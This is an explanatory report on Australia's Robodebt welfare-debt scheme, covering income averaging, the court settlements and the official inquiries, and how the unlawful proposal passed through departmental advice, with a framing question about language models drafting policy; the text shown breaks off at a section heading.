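# Robodebt and the use of language models to draft welfare policy

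## What was Robodebt, and what is model-drafted welfare policy?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019. A computer system took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with the income each person had reported to the welfare agency. People who could not explain a difference could end up with a debt. In November 2019 the national government conceded in court that a debt based only on this averaging was invalid. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in July 2023.

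Officials can now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to draft a welfare measure, summarise the law behind it or check its costing. They could not do this when Robodebt began. Whether policy made this way would repeat Robodebt's failures depends on how Australian welfare measures are made and where in that process the failures occurred.

### From a department's idea to a computer system

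Australians claim most social security payments through Centrelink, a government service that pays unemployed people, students and carers, among others. The amount depends on income, which has been assessed fortnight by fortnight since July 2010, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action over Robodebt. Recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and someone with irregular shifts may qualify for a different amount each time. The Australian Taxation Office holds a separate record of earnings, which comes from employers and covers the whole financial year.

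Two departments shared responsibility for the welfare system. The Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, ran Centrelink and made the payments. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. DHS came up with Robodebt, but DSS was responsible for the legislation the scheme had to satisfy.

A savings measure of this kind usually starts as a short paper to a minister. If the minister agrees, officials write a New Policy Proposal, the document a department uses to ask Cabinet to approve and fund a measure. Other departments comment on it, and the Department of Finance examines the costing. The proposal then goes to the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on spending and savings before the budget. Once the measure is approved, the department turns it into working rules and a computer system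 that applies them. Parliament votes on a change to the law only if someone has noticed that the measure needs one.

Robodebt moved along this route quickly:

- Late 2014: DHS raised the idea with DSS, whose lawyers and policy staff doubted that it fitted the legislation.
- 20 February 2015: Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed a paper agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal.
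- March 2015: The New Policy Proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March, without any mention of averaging, and Cabinet approved the measure for the May budget.
- 1 July 2015: The scheme began, after a pilot that started in April. A largely automated version, the Online Compliance Intervention, followed in July 2016.
- Late 2016: Heavy public criticism began. The government kept the scheme going for almost three more years.
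- November 2019: The government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income.
- 7 July 2023: The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, delivered its report.
- 11 March 2026: The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

The 2015 dates come largely from the Royal Commission's findings. Beach (2026) quoted those findings at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* when approving a second settlement. The published summary of the Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* covers the scheme's later course. The Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists all 57 recommendations, which range from the contents of New Policy Proposals to the auditing of automated decisions.

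The NACC had the narrower task of deciding whether particular people had acted corruptly at particular moments. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six people had acted corruptly. In 2015 one official intentionally misled DSS staff, and in 2017 another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

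### People, money and harm

The best-defined figures, which both Murphy and Beach used, come from the class action. The Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals differ slightly, with A$746 million reimbursed and A$1.751 billion in debts written off, according to extracts in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a compilation by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

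Other published counts are larger, mostly because they count different things. The class action had about 648,000 members, but that includes some 202,000 who received nothing under the first settlement and whose debts were not based on averaging. Centrelink had calculated most of those debts from payslips, bank statements and other information that people supplied. The figure of 470,000 that the government announced in May 2020 is a number of debts, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* shows, and one person could have several. The Royal Commission's figure of 866,857 refers to possible overpayments that officials initially hoped to pursue, found by comparing tax and welfare records for three financial years.

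Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a figure of 526,000 people on the day the Royal Commission reported. This count is the hardest to interpret, and the transcript, the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, does not define it. At the same event Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, spoke of the 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court "and tens of thousands of others". The court's figure is the safer count of people who faced an unlawful debt.

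The scheme also lost money. The government had expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of that coming from Robodebt. According to passages Albanese read out at the press conference, the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million, a net loss of roughly $565 million. That estimate leaves out the wider costs to the economy and society.

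Compensation has come in two rounds. In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. The settlement was roughly equivalent to interest on the money the Commonwealth had wrongly taken. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

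The Royal Commission made public thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024, two class members sought to reopen the settlement, relying on evidence that officials had known the scheme was illegal or had been recklessly indifferent to its illegality. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025. That September, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* compensation of $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

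Beach gave that approval on 23 June 2026 and set aside the 2021 orders. The Commonwealth must pay up to $548.5 million, which includes the $475 million, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administering the payments. Beach ruled that the deal was fair, but no court has tried the claim that officials knowingly broke the law. He nonetheless thought there was a serious case for it, especially for the period after early 2017, when the scheme's problems had become well known.

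Most people who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of $1,750. Others who had an averaged debt can receive $1,000 if they show that it caused them loss, and either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. Only people who registered, about 125,000 according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, will receive anything. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, as updated in October 2026.

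These sums measure the harm poorly. DHS recovered money by cutting current payments, taking tax refunds and drawing on bank accounts, often from people with little to spare. Many told the court in 2021 that they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats. The BBC's *Robodebt* reported that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident there had been others. The 2026 settlement therefore includes a new category of claimant for people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death.

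### What a language model does

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to instructions. Its developers adjust billions of numbers in the program until it predicts well how passages in a very large collection of writing continue, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When someone types a request, the program calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. Many systems can also search the web, read documents that the user supplies and run calculations, then add the results to the text the program is working from.

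This method can produce a competent policy brief in minutes. It can also produce fabrications, which are sources or facts that the model has invented, in the same confident tone as the rest of the brief. The basic procedure doesn't check a sentence about the Social Security Act against the Act itself. Someone has to supply the Act or connect the model to it, and even then the model may misread it. Two officials who ask the same question may also get different answers, because the model usually chooses words partly at random.

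In this report, model-drafted policy means a policy option, brief, costing, rule or legal summary that a language model has written or substantially revised and that officials then consider. For example, an official might ask a model for five ways to reduce overpayments, or for a first draft of a New Policy Proposal. Using a model to correct spelling does not count.

### Deciding cases and advising on policy

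Robodebt used no language model and no machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that people wrote. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after the government abandoned averaging. The steps that Murphy set out are clerical, and people chose all of them: match two records, divide a sum by a number of fortnights, compare the answer with what the person reported, send a letter and, if no adequate reply arrives, raise a debt. The computer could follow them exactly and still produce a false debt, because the error was in the rule.

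Each debt notice was a decision that a named person had to pay a particular sum. Unless that person produced better evidence, the government could start recovering the money without any official having looked at the file. This is automated decision-making, the use of a computer system to make, or help make, a decision about a particular person's rights or payments.

A model that drafts policy produces text, which doesn't affect anyone's payments until people act on it. If a draft misstates the law on income tests, an official has to accept the mistake, a minister has to put the proposal forward, Cabinet has to approve it and programmers have to build it before anyone receives a wrong debt. Any of them could catch the error. But if they all miss it, it reaches everyone the policy covers, unlike a mistake in one person's file, which harms only that person.

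People wrote Robodebt's advisory documents without AI. One of these, the New Policy Proposal of March 2015, is the closest thing in the scheme to a model-drafted policy. The debt notices are relevant to a different use of AI, where a model assesses claims or raises debts itself.

One use can also follow the other. For example, a model might draft the working rules for a new debt system, which an official then approves and programmers put into code. The draft is advice while the official is considering it, but once the code runs, its rules determine the outcome of cases, perhaps thousands a week.

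## How did income averaging create false debts, and why were they unlawful?

Robodebt calculated debts as if people had earned their income in equal fortnightly amounts. That assumption was wrong for nearly everyone with irregular work, and DHS could not lawfully raise a debt based on it alone.

### From a yearly total to a debt

The system often divided the total among the fortnights in the employment period recorded by the employer, rather than over the whole year. When the averaged figures suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline, as Murphy explained in the 2021 settlement judgment. If the person did not explain the difference by then, the system treated the averages as their real earnings, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt notice.

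The system averaged the income of people who did not respond, but the Royal Commission found that it also averaged the income of people who agreed with the tax-office figure, according to extracts compiled by Self Employed Australia. Someone could correctly confirm their yearly total and receive a false debt as a result. If a person supplied payslips for only some fortnights, the system filled the gaps with averages. The Acting Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), found that many people who complained had not realised their income would be averaged unless they entered it for every fortnight.

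DHS also often added a 10 per cent penalty. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), two lawyers who ran the main test cases against the scheme, calculated from government statistics that about 72 per cent of debts in its first version included the penalty (*An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*). The penalty was meant for people who had failed to report their income properly. DHS lawyers seem to have assumed that anyone with a debt produced by averaging had failed to do this, which the Royal Commission called "an extraordinary assumption".

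### Two worked examples

The figures below are invented and simpler than Centrelink's real rates. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. The first $150 that a person earns has no effect, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. For earnings between $150 and $1,150, the payment is therefore:

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 150)

At $1,150 the benefit reaches zero, and further earnings cannot reduce it.

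Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, or $26,000 in total. The work then stops, but the person remains listed as a casual employee, so the employer's record covers the whole year. The person claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and is correctly paid $500 each fortnight.

Averaging divides the $26,000 into $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. At that income the benefit would be $75, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid the person by $425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of $5,525, although the person owes nothing. The 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to $6,077.50.

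The yearly total and everything the person told Centrelink are accurate in this example. The error comes from averaging, which moves wages from months when the person was not claiming into months when they were. If the employer had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, and the system had used that date, it would have put all the money in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But accurate dates prevent the error only when pay is steady throughout the job, so they would not help someone who keeps the same job but moves from full-time to casual hours.

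Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose someone on the benefit all year alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $300 the next, and reports no income. In each of the 13 fortnights with earnings, the benefit should have been $425 instead of $500, so the person owes 13 × $75, or $975. But their yearly earnings of $3,900 average $150 a fortnight, which is the most anyone can earn without losing benefit, so the system finds no overpayment.

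Glenn saw averaging favour some of the people who complained and overstate the debts of others. Errors in both directions make the method worse as evidence, because nobody could tell from the yearly total whether an averaged debt was too high, too low or wholly false.

The system also had faults unrelated to averaging. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker warned that it sometimes counted income twice because it misidentified employers, and that it included income that should not have counted. DHS could correct faults like these with better matching or a manual check, but better software could not have fixed averaging, because a yearly total doesn't show how much a person earned each fortnight.

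### How many people had steady earnings

Averaging would have done little harm if most recipients had earned about the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, tested whether they did for the Royal Commission, using records that DSS supplied. The records covered five payments from 2010–11 to 2018–19, and about 91 per cent of the people DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019 had received one of those payments.

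Whiteford reported in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that, among people on youth payments who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent had a stable income over a financial year. The share was around 5 per cent on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, and on Austudy, a payment for older students. On the two parenting payments it was between 5 and 10 per cent.

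More than 90 per cent of people with variable earnings had periods when their income differed from their average by more than $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had differences of more than $200. Under the rates in the worked examples, a $200 error in a fortnight's income can change that fortnight's benefit by $100.

Many people also received benefits for only part of a year, as in the first example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year.

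The government should have expected this. Since 1980, Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, which produced the kind of earnings that averaging handled worst.

Whiteford's figures show that an official who knew only a person's yearly income had no good reason to think they had earned it evenly. The figures do not give a rate of false debts, because someone with irregular pay may also have under-reported it, and changes in earnings that stay below the free amount do not affect the benefit.

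DHS had early evidence that averaging would produce inaccurate debts. In 2015 it ran a two-stage pilot with 2,600 people, according to *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* by a later Ombudsman, Manthorpe (2021). The Royal Commission called the results "alarming". If they held at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. DHS averaged when people had not supplied usable fortnightly figures, so this rate meant that most people had not supplied them.

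*Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, reports that averaging produced errors in 95 per cent of cases during pilot testing, and that most of these errors overstated the debt. The Royal Commission's lower figure measures the share of all interventions that would lead to an averaged debt, not how often averaging gave a wrong answer. Whiteford's data on stable earnings would lead one to expect an error rate of roughly 95 per cent.

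DHS nonetheless told the Senate that the pilot had confirmed the assumptions behind the expected savings. In the same answer, it said that 85 per cent of the discrepancies in an earlier sample would result in a debt, averaging about $1,440. Its claim about the pilot is compatible with the Royal Commission's reading, because a debt counted towards the savings whether or not the person had been overpaid. A method that raised many false debts could therefore still look like a success.

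### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and welfare records was only the start of an inquiry. Data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and DHS investigated the roughly 20,000 that seemed riskiest. An officer asked the person for details. If those did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer could use legal powers to get records from the employer or a bank, and work out what the person had earned each fortnight.

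Robodebt reversed the onus of proof. The letter gave people a total and a period, and unless they could show that the averaged figures were wrong, DHS treated them as owing the money. Under the automated system, DHS also stopped asking employers for records, although it still had the power to. Glenn listed this among the main sources of the scheme's efficiency, along with automatic letters and having people enter their own data. DHS expected these changes to let it carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17.

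Many people could not realistically prove their earnings. The first reviews went back about five years, and people had already reported their income for those fortnights and been given no reason to keep payslips. Murphy noted that class members often had great difficulty getting payslips, bank statements or letters from former employers. An employer could have closed, and a casual worker might have had several employers. DHS was far better placed to obtain the records, but if nobody obtained them, the recipient had to pay the debt.

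Asking for a review did not reliably help. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, Centrelink often told people that it would not reconsider a debt until they produced payslips or bank statements, which they did not have. Only 1.1 per cent of debts went through a formal internal review, and many of the reviewing officers used averaging again.

Glenn's 2017 report largely accepted the arrangement. It concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made the decision, which means only that the system calculated correctly from the data it had. Glenn acknowledged that incomplete information could affect the amount of a debt, and recommended more help for people collecting evidence. But if a person didn't reply, DHS still had only a yearly income total and whatever the person had reported at the time.

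### What the law required

Under section 1223 of the Social Security Act 1991, a person owes a debt if they received a payment they were not entitled to. Entitlement to the payments Robodebt covered depended on income in each fortnight. To find an overpayment, DHS therefore had to show that the person had earned more in a particular fortnight than Centrelink had taken into account, not just more than expected over a year.

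The second requirement was that an official could decide someone owed a debt only if the available information could support that conclusion. Australian courts can overturn a decision as irrational if no logical reasoning leads from the evidence to the result. This test is narrower than whether the decision was wise or fair, and a mistaken decision can still pass it. Averaged debts failed it because many different patterns of fortnightly income can add up to the same yearly total, so the total cannot show that a person earned $1,000 in a given fortnight instead of nothing.

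DHS usually had direct evidence of what the person had earned in the fortnight in question, namely the person's own report. That report might have been wrong, and the department could legitimately check it, but the system replaced it with an assumption.

Lawyers made these arguments in public for years before the government accepted them. Peter Hanks, an administrative law barrister, told a conference in July 2017 that averaging was unlawful, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. Hanks later appeared in the test cases.

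### Deanna Amato's case

The first of those cases shows why it took so long to get the question before a judge. In June 2018 Centrelink raised a debt of $3,725.04 against Madeleine Masterton, who had studied and worked part-time several years earlier. Victoria Legal Aid challenged the debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Within a week Centrelink cut it to $602.87. Centrelink then recalculated without averaging, accepted the income Masterton had originally declared and found that she owed nothing. The Commonwealth argued that the court had nothing to decide because there was no longer a debt.

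Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case in June 2019, for Deanna Amato. She had worked for one employer throughout the 2011–12 financial year, full-time at first and then as a casual after she started studying in February. She received Austudy for six fortnights from April to June. Centrelink averaged her income over all 26 fortnights of the year, so it counted part of her earlier full-time wages as income in the fortnights when she received Austudy. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, this overstated her income in those six fortnights almost fourfold.

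Centrelink alleged that Deanna Amato owed $2,754, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), although Browne and Brumby-Rendell later put the debt at $3,215.38. Centrelink had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived, but she was no longer on benefits and had no duty to update her details. She learned of the debt when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87.

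After she sued, Centrelink obtained her payslips from her employers, as it would have done under the old process. It calculated that it had overpaid her by $1.48 and waived that amount. Her lawyers later used a freedom of information request to get the workings, which showed that Centrelink had underpaid her by just over $480.

By this time the government had received advice from the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General. The advice, given in September 2019, concluded that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security legislation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It did not bind any court, but the government was now defending a method that its own leading barrister thought unlawful. DSS lawyers had already raised doubts in 2014.

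On 19 November 2019, a week after Amato's lawyers filed their submissions, DHS told its staff by email that it would no longer raise a debt based only on "our own averaging of ATO [tax office] income data". In the same email, which The New Daily (2019) published, DHS said it would now look for more information even if the person did not respond.

The Canberra Times reported that the government conceded the main points of Amato's case in a letter to the court the following Monday. On 27 November, with both sides' agreement, Justice Davies made orders declaring that the demand for payment was not valid, because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied, on the information available, that Amato owed the debt. The penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were also unlawful, and the Commonwealth had to pay her $92.06 in interest and her legal costs.

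According to a note attached to the orders, Centrelink had assumed that Amato earned her income in equal fortnightly amounts. It had no evidence for this, and the income she had declared was evidence against it. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

### What the courts did and did not decide

The court made these orders by consent because the Commonwealth had conceded before the December hearing, so it did not hear both sides argue about averaging. The note came from the parties' joint letter, although newspapers attributed its words to the judge. Amato's case therefore produced no contested judgment, though a Deloitte report later attributed an invented passage to the case.

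Official accounts are often imprecise about what the Federal Court decided. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement released with the findings, described the court as having "found" the scheme unlawful. That description has some basis, because the court formally declared Amato's debt invalid. But the declaration concerned only one person's debt, and it carries less weight as a precedent than a ruling after full argument would have.

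The class action extended the concession to everyone else. In February 2020 the Commonwealth did not dispute that averaged income gave it no legal basis for a debt. In July it admitted that a debt was invalid if it depended even partly on averaging, unless other information could show that the person's fortnightly income had been consistent.

Murphy then made agreed declarations as part of the 2021 settlement. A debt decision was invalid if four conditions held:

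- The person's payment depended on their fortnightly income.
- The Commonwealth assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- It relied only on tax-office data for that assumption, without evidence that they were likely to have earned at a constant rate.
- It reached the assumed figure by averaging income over a longer period.

The third condition matters most because it allows a debt based on averaging if there is good evidence of steady pay, such as a full-time contract with fixed wages.

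Murphy stressed that the judgment did not decide who would have won at trial. A judge has to estimate each side's chances to tell whether a settlement is fair, and Murphy's comments on the law were estimates made for that purpose. Murphy thought people who had paid averaged debts had good prospects of recovering their money under a principle that the House of Lords set out in *Woolwich*, a British tax case. The principle generally entitles a citizen to repayment of money that a public authority demanded without legal power. Australia's High Court had not ruled on it, but Murphy expected Australian courts to follow it.

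The Commonwealth's main defence was that some people really had been overpaid, and that it should be allowed to keep what they owed. Murphy rated its chances as poor. The Commonwealth had offered no evidence of such debts except for the people leading the class action, and it could still calculate a real debt properly and then ask for the money. An averaged debt could therefore be unlawful even if the person happened to owe something. When Centrelink recalculated a debt from payslips, the new debt could be valid. The class action's lawyers argued that the original letter made these debts invalid as well, but Murphy thought the argument weak.

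Murphy also doubted the claim that the Commonwealth had been negligent, mainly because it was unclear whether the Commonwealth owed recipients a duty of care when raising debts. The settlement left that question undecided. Beach set aside the 2021 orders when approving the second settlement in 2026, but the Amato orders were made in a separate case and did not depend on them.

The case against averaging is strong, although no court ruled on it in a contested case. The Commonwealth conceded even though it had a great deal of money at stake and so a strong reason to defend the method. Before then, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review Centrelink decisions, had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions up to May 2017. The government neither followed those decisions nor appealed to a court to settle the question. The Robodebt Royal Commission later concluded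 that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Act.

### Averaging as a last resort

Defenders of the scheme could point out that Centrelink had averaged income for years before 2015, and that the Act's rules on fortnightly income did not change when Robodebt began. In 2018 DHS gave the Ombudsman a version of this defence, saying that averaging used the best available evidence and applied only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide better evidence.

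According to Manthorpe, officers historically averaged income only as a last resort, when neither the person nor third parties such as employers could supply the figures. The Royal Commission found that averaging happened in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result reflected their actual earnings. Such agreement is evidence about the person's fortnightly income. If someone confirms that they worked the same hours all year, dividing their yearly pay by 26 is reasonable.

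Robodebt kept income averaging but dropped most of the investigation. It treated tax-office data as the primary source of information about earnings and averaged that data automatically whenever the person did not supply an acceptable alternative. DHS could not reasonably call the result the best available evidence, because it had chosen not to ask employers for their records. In Amato's case, those records reduced the debt to $1.48.

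Some older debts were unlawful even though an officer had investigated them. If the officer asked everyone and still could not find out how the person's earnings were spread over the year, the averaged figure was a guess. Manthorpe recommended that when people asked for a review of debts from before 2015, Services Australia should cancel any part based solely on averaging, however long ago it had raised the debt. It should also refund what they had paid if they owed nothing else.

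Manthorpe's recommendations also covered cases where nobody could supply the missing figures, which officials had thought made averaging necessary. When reviewing existing debts, Services Australia should decide these cases on whatever other evidence it held. If there was not enough evidence of an overpayment, there was no lawful basis for a debt, even though the government would sometimes fail to recover money that a person owed.

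## How did an unlawful proposal pass through the advice process?

In November 2014, a DSS official wrote that debts calculated by averaging income would not comply with social security law. Less than five months later, the Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme based on papers that did not mention averaging or any need for new legislation.

The fullest account of those months comes from the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which used thousands of internal documents and held private hearings with 39 witnesses. Most of the witnesses were recalling events from ten years earlier, so the emails and drafts are usually better evidence than their memories.

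### An idea for clearing a backlog

The proposal came from the DHS branch that looked for overpayments. Early in 2014 Jason Ryman, a director there, collected ideas for faster checks. A paper of 28 March already contained the main features of Robodebt. DHS would tell people what the tax-office data showed, and if they did nothing, it would apply the data to their records. Ryman asked colleagues why DHS needed to verify data from a trusted source. He added that for earnings DHS "would need to make some assumptions" about how income was spread over time.

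In June, Ryman wrote a minute arguing that the law did not prevent averaging, since he read one section of the Social Security Act as permitting it. Scott Britton, the branch's head, approved the minute. Ryman thought the obstacle was a departmental policy that allowed officers to average matched data only as a last resort, and he hoped to use the government's deregulation agenda to change it.

In July, a DHS lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman told colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

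In October, DHS analysts counted 866,857 uninvestigated discrepancies from three financial years. They also tested averaging on past records. It produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of cases for 2010–11 and made debts about 13 per cent larger across all three years. The increase in debts should have worried them, because the choice of method cannot change how much people owe.

In the first draft of the New Policy Proposal, from December 2014, DHS staff wrote that the scheme might use "an income smoothing methodology", their term for averaging. They thought it would need a change in departmental policy. In the checklist at the end, they answered that someone had assessed the legal risk and that the measure did not need legislation. The NACC found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about either the draft or the checklist.

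### What DSS knew by Christmas

DSS officials heard about the idea at meetings with DHS in October. One later told the NACC that it had seemed laughable, and another that it was bad enough to make them want to swear, but neither gave DHS any sign of this.

Instead, DSS asked for advice internally. On 7 November an acting director in its policy area replied that the method was flawed because the law required employment income to be assessed fortnightly. The debts could therefore be wrong in law, and it was unclear how an official could validly decide that anyone owed them. The adviser added that "we can't see how such decisions could be defended in a tribunal or court", especially when DHS had the power to get the real figures from employers. The adviser also warned that some debts would be too high, that people might be discouraged from appealing, and that DSS could not let a debt calculated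 this way "reach a tribunal".

Five days later Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, told colleagues that they would take the idea "off the table" and inform DHS once the lawyers had confirmed the problem. The lawyers did not reply until 18 December, and their one-sentence advice was more cautious than the policy advice. They wrote that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Someone who wanted the scheme to go ahead could read "may" as leaving the question open. The Christmas shutdown had begun by the time the advice arrived, and nobody at DSS passed it to DHS.

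### The brief to the minister

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, for a brief on how the department protected the welfare system from fraud and error and how it could improve. In a January 2015 interview he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

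Mark Withnell, who ran the DHS division responsible for compliance, drafted the brief under the close supervision of his superior, deputy secretary Malisa Golightly. The version of 15 January went to Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, and described averaging plainly. DHS would use averaging in place of "the current cumbersome process" of working out income for each fortnight, and expected gross savings of A$1.2 billion. The plan would need changes to policy and perhaps to legislation.

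On 20 January DSS objected in writing, telling DHS that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income" and that neither current policy nor legislation supported it. Two days later Andrew Whitecross, a DSS policy manager, told Withnell on a conference call that averaging could identify cases worth checking but could not establish a debt without more information. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this. He replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the information and could not reach $1.2 billion if it left out the weaker cases.

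Changing the law would not have been a simple solution either. The discrepancies went back to 2010, so Parliament would have had to change the rules for payments people had already received. Whitecross thought this "pretty fatal" to the plan.

On the day of the call, a DHS officer drafted a question asking the department's lawyers whether anything prevented DHS from applying averaged income in the new process. Ryman told her to hold off because he thought they were "very safe" on the policy advice they had. But the day before, the team responsible for debt policy had said that the question was for the team responsible for the income test. The DHS lawyers had advised on the scheme a week earlier, but only on whether DHS could require people to respond online and whether it could apply the result automatically if they did not. Ryman had asked them those two questions and not whether averaging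 was lawful.

The same afternoon, Withnell removed every mention of averaging and of a need for legislation from the attachment describing the proposal. DSS restored the point about legislation, but in a weaker form. Golightly had complained about how forceful DSS's comments were and asked why the department could not simply say that the proposal needed a change in the law. DSS then dropped its warning that the scheme would fundamentally change how income was assessed.

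The resulting Executive Minute, the formal brief to Morrison, was dated 12 February. It stated that DSS had advised that the initiative would need legislative change, but it did not explain why or mention averaging by name. It also claimed that DHS could carry out the clean-up under existing arrangements, although policy and legislative changes would strengthen it. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal and keep working with DSS on changes to policy and legislation.

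### The meeting of 27 February

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, said Golightly told her on 25 or 26 February that Morrison wanted to go ahead without legislation. Morrison denied saying this, and the NACC accepted his denial. It thought Golightly might have got the idea from Payne, whose notes of a call with Golightly on 2 February include the question of what they could do without legislating. The NACC thought a more likely explanation was that senior public servants generally believed a measure was less likely to proceed if it had to get through the Senate.

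Wilson consulted Kimber and then gave Golightly what she called DSS's "bottom line", that DHS could not change how it calculated income without new legislation.

At 9:30 am on 27 February, Withnell and Britton went to DSS to meet Kimber and his manager, Paul McBride. Withnell described a "revised proposal" and told them that DHS would not use averaging to calculate debts. He admitted this to both inquiries, and McBride confirmed it, although Britton did not remember hearing it.

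After the meeting Withnell had Ryman make three changes to the New Policy Proposal:

- Ryman deleted the explanation that DHS would assess people using tax-office income "equally distributed over the duration of employment".
- In its place he put a statement that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".
- In the checklist he recorded that the measure needed no legislative amendment.

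Ryman sent the new draft to Britton at 1:37 that afternoon. The scheme itself had not changed, and DHS still intended to average the income of anyone who did not respond.

Some DSS staff still had doubts. One wrote on 2 March that the "no" in the checklist did not match his understanding of the law. A DSS lawyer, who had complained about a "ridiculous timeframe" of two days, advised on 4 March that the package clearly needed some legislation, and that how much would depend on the details. DSS asked DHS to record this in the checklist. Ryman lacked access to the secure email system, so one of DSS's warnings had to go through budget staff and took three days to reach him, and a second message apparently never reached him. Kimber also wrote directly to Britton, who acknowledged the email, but DHS did not change the entry.

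The NACC could not establish why. Britton and Ryman may have been confident they were right. They may also have misread advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, which concluded on about 6 March that the government did not need legislation to authorise spending on the measure. Whether the government could pay for the scheme was a separate question from whether people would owe the resulting debts, and Ryman said he had understood the difference.

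DSS then stopped pressing the issue. Wilson saw the new statement and the checklist and took them as an assurance from DHS that it had given up averaging. On 20 March one of her officials listed the parts of the package that might need legislation and did not include income matching. Ryman took the omission as confirmation that DSS saw no legal problem.

### Why the scheme depended on averaging

The figures in the proposal were hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing would change. DHS planned about 867,000 interventions over three years, or 289,000 a year, but it could manually investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year. At that rate, the backlog would have taken almost 29 years to clear. Some drafts allowed four years, but even then DHS would have had to work more than seven times as fast.

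The projected $1.2 billion came to roughly $1,400 per intervention. DHS's costings assumed that a computer would, at little expense, average the income of each person who failed to respond. Without that assumption, DHS would have needed far more compliance officers, whom nobody had proposed hiring.

Withnell told the NACC that he had expected DHS to return to its old method and to use averaging only after a full manual investigation had failed. Under questioning he accepted that, if this were true, DHS had given Cabinet a plan that nobody had worked out or costed. The NACC called his evidence on this point a deliberate lie. It noted that he had extensively edited a draft brief from July 2015, during the pilot. In that brief, staff reported that 60 per cent of people had not responded and that DHS was raising debts against them from the matched data. Golightly decided not to send the brief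 to Campbell.

### How little Cabinet read

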